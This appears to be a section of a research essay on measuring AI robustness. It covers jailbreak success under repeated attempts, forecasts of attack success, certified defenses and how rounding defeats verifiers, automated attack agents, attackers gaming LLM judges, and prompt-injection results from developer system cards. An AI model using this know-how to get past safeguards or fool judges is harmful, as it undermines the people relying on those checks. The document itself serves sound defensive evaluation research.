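### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$. Suppose $p$ is 0.3%. Then 300 attempts all fail with probability

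$$0.997^{300} \approx 41\%$$

A tester who stopped there would often conclude that the attack doesn't work. But someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 95\%$$

After $N$ failures and no successes, the tester can be 95% confident only that the attack's success rate per attempt, $p$, is below about $3/N$, which is 1% for 300 failures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds within 90 attempts about 60% of the time, and within 400 attempts about 98% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million failures.

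All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one set of 100 attempts per request was really a single attempt repeated 100 times, because the prompt never changed and they had set the model to always give its most likely answer. They reran the experiments with random sampling, and now recommend counting the model's distinct responses, which would have revealed the mistake.

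Success rates also vary from one request to the next, so the average can mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested two defenses on 100 harmful requests, with 100 attempts at each. One defense has the model assess a request before answering it, and the other screens requests with a separate classifier. Self-assessment stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet at least one attempt succeeded on 12 requests against self-assessment and on 10 against the classifier, because the classifier failed often on a few requests while self-assessment failed rarely on slightly more. An attacker who can keep trying would therefore succeed on about as many requests against either defense.

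Repeated attempts can also make a defense look worse than it is. An attack's result is a valid upper bound on robustness only if the successes are real, and a jailbreak is harder to check than a misclassified image. Someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful, and researchers usually leave that to another model. If that model wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers. The success rate also depends on the standard for harm. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests by their main criterion, but they found operationally useful details in the answers to only 24.

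### Predicting what a bigger attack would find

Testers can't make millions of attempts on every request, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did. Many prompts that usually fail have a small chance of succeeding. The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test, fits a line to how they grow with the number of prompts, and extends that line to more prompts. In one set of misuse tests, forecasts for 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger that testing hasn't revealed, but too rough to certify that a model is safe.

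Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of requests that an attacker breaks with repeated attempts. They assume that success probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If the attacker breaks a share $S_n$ of requests within $n$ attempts each, the predicted share for a larger number $N$ is

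$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tester estimates $\alpha$ from how unevenly the successes are spread. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts will break about 80%. Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 12 combinations of attacker, target model and judge. When they used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

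The best attack can depend on the number of attempts, so testing each attack once can miss the one that is stronger over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitalization did worse than a model trained to write attacks when each had one attempt. Random changes were ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

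The formula assumes that every request will eventually be broken, since the predicted share approaches 100% as $N$ grows. That assumption is false if a fixed filter blocks the same prompt in the same way every time. Feng and colleagues also warn that the estimates apply only to the requests and the combination of attacker, model and judge used to produce them.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers derived a curve that predicts an attack's success from the capability gap between the two models. It implies that a model that resists today's attackers may not resist more capable ones later. But all the attackers imitated human testers,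 so the curve may not extend to new kinds of attack.

A change of method can matter more than additional effort. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP rewrote its prompts over several rounds. Of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came in the first round, and few new ones came by the third. This decline suggests that more rounds of TAP would find little, but not that other attacks would find little. The most effective attack on the newest model in the study, Fable 5.1, was a different one that used no rounds of revision.

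These forecasts correct for a tester's limited budget, but they don't put an upper limit on what an attacker outside the tested group could do. For example, extrapolating from GCG's low success rate against R2D2 could not have shown that a different form of prompt would break that defense every time.

### Proofs of robustness

To get a lower bound, researchers need a proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. For any one model and threat model,

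$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A formal verifier, a program that calculates which outputs a network could produce, can provide such a proof. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could choose from, then works out the lowest and highest values each layer could produce. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the cap can succeed.

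The ranges are usually too wide because the method doesn't account for how values depend on each other. For example, if two values are copies of the same pixel, their difference is always zero, but if each lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the method computes a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove that a safe input is safe. More exact verifiers split the problem into cases and solve each one, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

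Whether a verifier succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks with the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10. They trained one on adversarial examples alone and the other to imitate the first while also keeping the verifier's ranges narrow. The table shows both at the usual cap of 8/255, along with SortNet, whose design makes certification easier, and the best network on RobustBench.

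| Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not listed |
| SortNet | 54.84% | Not listed | 40.39% |
| Trained to be verified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Trained on adversarial examples alone | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |

For the network trained to be verified, true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so AutoAttack missed almost nothing. For the one trained on adversarial examples alone, it lies somewhere between about zero and 41.99%. The zero is an estimate, because the researchers stopped after the verifier failed on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. That network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. Making the first network verifiable lowered its ordinary accuracy by nearly 20 points.

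SortNet instead limits how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. If a score can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance (the Lipschitz constant), and it would have to fall by $m$ before the answer changed, then the answer is safe within a distance of $m/K$. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of this type as the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters, but their results don't belong in the table because they measured the total change to an image instead of capping the change to each pixel.

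The best attacked accuracy in the table is 33 points higher than the best certified accuracy. This gap shows how much less robustness researchers can prove than they can claim from failed attacks. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure the uncertainty about any single one. Part of it may come from real weaknesses that AutoAttack missed, and part from the difficulty of training networks that a verifier can handle.

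Neither kind of figure corrects for a badly chosen threat model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the 73.71% network, reports that people also couldn't classify many of the altered images that the network got wrong. Some changes within the 8/255 cap may therefore alter what an image appears to show, so 100% robust accuracy may not be a sensible goal.

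### Randomized smoothing

Another method, randomized smoothing, can certify a network without analyzing its layers. It turns the original classifier into a new one that answers by majority vote:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Classify every copy with the original network.
3. Return the class that the network chose most often.

A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the vote by only a limited amount. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the leading class and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the answer can't change within a distance of

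$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ with $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$ gives a radius of 0.58.

The probabilities are estimated from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 when $\sigma = 0.25$. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Certifying the 8/255 cap would therefore require nearly twice as much noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

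This is one reason smoothing is more common for threat models that limit the total change. Smoothing is also slow, since every answer requires many passes through the network. Researchers are trying to speed it up, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster version on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

### When rounding defeats a verifier

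A proof about a network usually treats the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The exact answer is 1, which a computer returns in double precision. In single precision, it can't store $2^{24} + 1$, so it rounds down to $2^{24}$ and returns 0. The order of operations can also change the result, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

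Rounding errors can change a network's prediction when two classes have almost equal scores. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used these errors to construct adversarial images for networks that a verifier had certified as robust. The paper also showed that someone who can alter the network can make a verifier called CROWN give wrong results. This would matter to a company that relied on a verifier before accepting a network from an untrusted supplier.

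Rounding is a less serious problem than the weaknesses attacks usually reveal, because a verifier can allow for the largest possible rounding error. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks* also suggests using networks that calculate with whole numbers. But until a verifier accounts for the arithmetic of the deployed system, its certificate describes an idealized network, and an attacker may be able to exploit the difference between that network and the deployed one.

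### How far certificates reach for language models

A certificate needs a precise set of permitted inputs and a precise definition of failure. Image classifiers have both, but for jailbreaks the permitted inputs include every way of wording a request, and no formula defines a harmful answer. Language models are also harder to analyze. Hu and colleagues avoided attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate words to one another, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz limit.

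Narrower guarantees are possible. A 2023 method called erase-and-check runs a filter on a prompt, then on the prompt with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit of, say, 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful. If the filter detects a harmful request without a suffix, adding one of up to 20 tokens can't hide it, because one of the shortened versions will be the original request. The guarantee doesn't cover reworded requests or requests the filter would have missed anyway.

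For prompt injection, a developer can instead restrict the agent's actions. If an agent has no means of sending money, no injected text can make it send any. This guarantee holds even if the model follows the injected instructions. However, a useful agent can usually take some actions that an attacker would want to trigger.

### Is cryptography any different?

Supporters of attack-based testing can reply that cryptography also relies largely on failed attacks. Nobody has proved that the encryption standard AES is secure, or that ordinary computers can't factor large numbers quickly. People believe both claims mainly because decades of attempts to disprove them have failed. Banks rely on this kind of evidence, so it might seem unreasonable to demand proofs from people who build classifiers.

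The reply is correct that confidence doesn't always require proof. But how much a failed attack should raise confidence depends on the attacker. Suppose 90% of new defenses are weak, and a good attacker breaks nine out of ten weak ones. If a defense survives, the chance that it is weak falls from 90% to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 47\%$$

If a defense that survived one automated attacker still has a 47% chance of being breakable, surviving a second attacker that is equally good and fails for unrelated reasons lowers that chance to about 8%. The chance stays at 47% if the second attacker misses the same flaws as the first. A thousand runs of one automated attacker may therefore add less confidence than one run each of two attackers that work differently.

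Cryptography has two advantages that most adversarial defenses lack. First, cryptographers make precise claims, usually about how many operations an attack would need. The developer of an adversarial defense could also make a testable claim, such as that a particular kind of attacker will break fewer than 1% of a given set of requests in 1,000 attempts each, but "resists jailbreaks" is too vague to test properly. Second, cryptographers concentrate their efforts on a few mathematical problems that many systems depend on, so a failed attack on one of those problems is evidence about every system that relies on it. Builders of adversarial defenses usually propose a new mechanism each time, with no record of surviving attacks.

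Cipher designers also leave a safety margin by choosing keys long enough that an attack can improve enormously and still be impractical. By contrast, a classifier with 60% robust accuracy already fails on 40% of inputs, and an attacker may need only one of them.

Time and attention also matter, but they don't guarantee security. HAWK survived two years of expert review before an AI model found a much faster attack. Time counts only if people spent it attacking the defense. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, so outsiders often can't tell whether many experts have failed to break a defense or none have tried.

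Among adversarial defenses, adversarial training with PGD comes closest to the record of a cipher that has survived public attack. Mądry and colleagues stated a precise threat model in 2017 and released their networks for others to attack. Neither Athalye's team nor AutoAttack overturned their claim, and the best networks on RobustBench still build on the method. This is good evidence that the measured robustness is mostly real, but it covers only small changes to an image's pixels, and the networks still misclassify many of the images.

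## Would cheap automated attackers make strong testing routine?

In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues paid $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees for an agent to attack one defense, depending on the model. Attacking all 75 defenses in their benchmark took 24 to 56 hours on a single-GPU machine, or roughly 20 to 45 minutes per defense. At the lowest price, attacking the defenses in all 1,652 papers they first collected would have cost about $840, if every paper had come with working code.

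Human attackers cost far more than automated ones. The seven experts who attacked the defense in *Render Before Reading* earned about $139 an hour. At that rate, the two and a half hours Carlini needed for his recorded attack would cost about $350, and a 40-hour week would cost about $5,600.

The agents usually failed, so a successful attack cost more than these fees suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheapest model, broke 6 of the 51 research implementations, at about $4 each. The most expensive, o1, broke three, at about $64 each. Both cost less than an hour of expert time. But the agents probably broke the easier defenses, and spending more on the same agents might not have broken the rest.

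Cheap attacks would also ease an incentive problem. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defense worth publishing, so attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. Outsiders may therefore not attack a new defense for years, if ever. Researchers wouldn't need a publication to justify a test that costs a few dollars.

### The proposed minimum

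*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should have to withstand an agent that writes attacks. If a defense can't, "its robustness claims are not credible". This rule doesn't imply that a defense that passes is robust.

Croce and Hein made equally modest claims for AutoAttack in 2020, but researchers still came to rank defenses by their AutoAttack scores. They could come to use an attack agent the same way. Nasr and colleagues warn that defense builders should not treat automated attacks as a target.

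The proposal also doesn't specify the model, the budget, the number of runs or what the agent may see, so a builder could run a weak model once and report that the defense had survived. It also goes further than the experiments behind it, in which people chose the attack's objective for the agent. In AutoAdvExBench, which comes closer to the proposed test, the best ensemble of agents broke only 37% of the research implementations.

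Many of those failures came from coding problems rather than robustness. A sensible version of the rule would count a failed attack only if the agent had shown that its attack could work. Zimmermann's planted adversarial examples are one way to check this for image classifiers. For language models, the tester could switch the defense off and see whether the same attack then succeeds.

### Getting the defense to run

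Of 211 defense papers with public code, Carlini and colleagues could get only 46 (22%) to run. They had already left out near-duplicates, and they gave up on most of the others after a few hours. The usual obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training the model. These problems don't suggest that the papers were wrong.

The fee of $0.51 therefore leaves out most of the cost. Three hours of setup at $139 an hour would cost more than $400, about 800 times the fee. A testing program that paid people to prepare each defense would save much less than one that paid only the model fees.

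Today's agents could probably do some of this setup. But an agent can't recover a trained network that its builders never released. It would have to train a new one, perhaps guessing at the settings, and breaking the new network would be weaker evidence that the original is vulnerable.

The builders can solve this problem much more easily than anyone else because they already have a working copy. They could publish the trained network, a packaged software environment and a script that reproduces the reported accuracy. Nasr and colleagues also ask them to make the defense easy for people to query by hand. If conferences required these things for acceptance, automated testing would become practical for most new defenses, though not for old ones.

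### The cost of attacking a language model

Attacking a language model takes much more computation than attacking an image classifier. *Claudini* allowed $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations for each harmful request in its final test on OpenAI's safeguard model. The full AutoAttack suite needed 6,683 passes per image on one network that Melis and colleagues tested. If each pass takes about $10^{10}$ operations, which is typical of a large CIFAR-10 classifier, the suite needed about $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations per image, and *Claudini* allowed more than 4,000 times as many per request.

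That is still affordable for a model of this size. A data-center chip sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 12 minutes per request, or a little over eight hours for all 40 requests. At $3 an hour, the whole test would cost about $25. Developing the attack costs extra, but the agent did that on a much smaller budget per run.

Other automated attacks, such as GPT-Red and the $100,000 attack on HAWK, cost far more. Automated attacks therefore range from tests any graduate student could afford to ones only a few companies can run.

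Access also limits who can run these tests. The optimizers in *Claudini* need the target's gradients, which outsiders can't get for most leading models. Outsiders have to use attacks that need only the model's answers, while the developer can run both kinds.

A low budget also conflicts with the usual standard in security. Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit the attacker's computation. They would not call a defense secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day. By that standard, a $25 test can show that a defense is broken, but passing the test is a poor reason to trust the defense.

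### Scores that an attacker can game

An automated attacker needs a score to select which attempts to keep. Carlini and colleagues chose image defenses for their benchmark partly because a program can easily check whether an attack succeeded.

Whether an attack on a language model has succeeded is often a matter of opinion. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer or of an attack. If a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Even people can struggle to judge an answer, since someone without expertise can't tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

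Rando and colleagues identify three faults in the usual practice of letting another language model judge:

- Judges are less accurate than people. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.
- An attack can fool the judge as well as the target. A real success may then look like a failure, or the reverse.
- A defense may use a filter that resembles the judge. If the two are the same model, the judge will approve every answer that gets past the filter, and the defense will appear perfectly safe.

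Automation makes the first two faults worse. A person who tries ten prompts will probably read all ten answers, but a program that tries thousands keeps whatever scores highest, so it tends to find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand, which takes some of the human time that automation was supposed to save.

Testers also have to measure whether a defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request would pass any jailbreak test. For an image classifier, accuracy on unaltered images is enough, but Rando and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no single equivalent measure.

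Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking, because the attacker often wants a specific action. A program can check whether the agent sent the email, deleted the file or revealed a planted secret. Anthropic's tests of browser agents include such a checker in every simulated environment. I expect routine automated testing to work for prompt injection well before it works for jailbreaks.

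Rando and colleagues also argued that automated search over text was too weak to find the worst attacks. That was accurate in early 2025, but Nasr's attacks later that year and GPT-Red in 2026 made it outdated. Success is still difficult to measure, and a stronger attacker will exploit a flawed scoring method more effectively.

### What AI developers report

In the system cards it publishes about each new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports tests by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new model. In coding tasks, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

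Anthropic's July 2026 system card covers Claude Opus 5, and its September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows how many of the 40 coding scenarios Shade broke, with the share of successful attempts in brackets. In all of these tests, the models could reason before acting, and Anthropic had switched off the probes that screen incoming data for injected instructions.

| Model | July card | September card |
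| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 (7.03%) | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 (0.31%) | 7 (0.3%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 (0.56%) | 27 (2.68%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 in July, Fable 5 in September | 8 (0.45%) | 31 (9.70%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not listed | 31 (9.26%) |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Shade broke almost four times as many scenarios in September as in July. The most likely reason is that Anthropic changed what it tested. The September tests were the first to include a feature of the released products that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flags them. Opus 4.8 is much easier to attack. The results for Sonnet 5 barely changed, which suggests that Shade itself had not become much stronger.

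If this explanation is right, a safeguard against one kind of misuse made the product more vulnerable to another. The July figures were accurate for the newer models but not for what customers would be using. Turning on the probes reduced the number of scenarios broken for Fable 5.1 from 31 to 18.

The September card also shows how misleading a fixed set of attacks can be. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people had written for other models, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. Shade's attempts succeeded 9.26% of the time. The scenarios differed, so the ratio isn't exact, but the first figure alone would give a very different impression of the model.

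Anthropic points out that real attackers, unlike Shade in its test, usually can't practice on the exact scenario or make 200 attempts without risking detection. But Shade also had a disadvantage, because Gray Swan didn't train it on the model under test. Jain and colleagues found that attacks often transfer poorly between models, so a version trained on the newest model might do better.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. In the July tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5. All of the about 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where Shade succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

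Anthropic uses human attackers as well. For the July card, it tried professional testers' attacks on browser agents ten times in each of 129 environments. The attacks succeeded in 11 environments against Opus 5, and in none when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards. But according to the September card, its browser attacks came from tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed them on newer ones. Earlier cards included a live contest in which people attacked the latest model directly. The contest for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

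OpenAI and Google have given outsiders less data to compare than Anthropic has. The news site VentureBeat examined what the three companies disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic gave attack success rates for different uses and for 1 to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores and Google gave only improvements over its earlier models, and neither showed how attack success rose with more attempts. All three used outside testers, and OpenAI used more than 400. OpenAI has since published much more about its automated attacker in its work on GPT-Red.

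Nobody appears to have counted how many defense papers published in 2026 include an attack by an agent. *Render Before Reading* includes one, along with attacks by reinforcement learning and by paid experts. For image classifiers, AutoAttack is still the usual test. The proposal in *Claudini* is therefore not yet standard practice.

### Dividing the work

Since a break is easy to confirm and a failed attack is hard to interpret, it makes sense to run the cheapest attacks first and stop when one succeeds. The builders of a defense would supply a working package. Testers would then run a fixed suite of attacks or a collection of old prompts, which would eliminate the weakest defenses within minutes or hours. Agents with full access to the code would attack the rest in several runs, preferably using models from more than one company. Experts would attack only the defenses that survived.

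How much expert time this saves depends on how many weak defenses the agent breaks. Suppose 90 of 100 new defenses are weak. An agent that breaks 81 of them leaves experts with 19 to examine, nine weak and ten sound. If each takes a week, the expert work costs about $106,000 instead of $556,000. But if the agent breaks only 37 of the 100, as the best ensemble did in 2025, experts still have 63 to examine.

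Even 19 defenses may be too many for the available experts. The experts could start with those that people intend to deploy and those presented as offering something new. They would also save time by reading the agent's logs to see which parts of the defense it managed to run and where it got stuck. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers about every defense in the system. They also advise builders, who know their own defense best, to spend some time attacking it by hand.

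Someone reading the results needs to know how hard the attacker tried. A report on any automated test should therefore disclose:

- The attacker's name and version, what it could see, and whether anyone adapted or trained it against this defense.
- The exact system under test, including filters, probes and any fallback to another model.
- The number of attempts and separate runs, the computation used, and the cost. Carlini and colleagues ask for these even though their benchmark sets no limits.
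- Success per attempt and per test case, with the results for each case.
- How the tester judged success, how often people checked the judge, and how well the defended system still did its normal work.
- How many runs ended because the agent crashed, refused or ran out of budget, and whether the attack worked on an undefended version.
- What people contributed, such as choosing the objective, giving hints or restarting the agent when it got stuck.

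Errors will still get through. In September, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had mislabeled some earlier results. Tests described as running without the model's reasoning had used it, because a default setting had changed. Gray Swan could correct the results because it found out which setting each run used. Testers should therefore keep the full configuration and logs of every run, including the failures, and let outsiders inspect them where that is safe.
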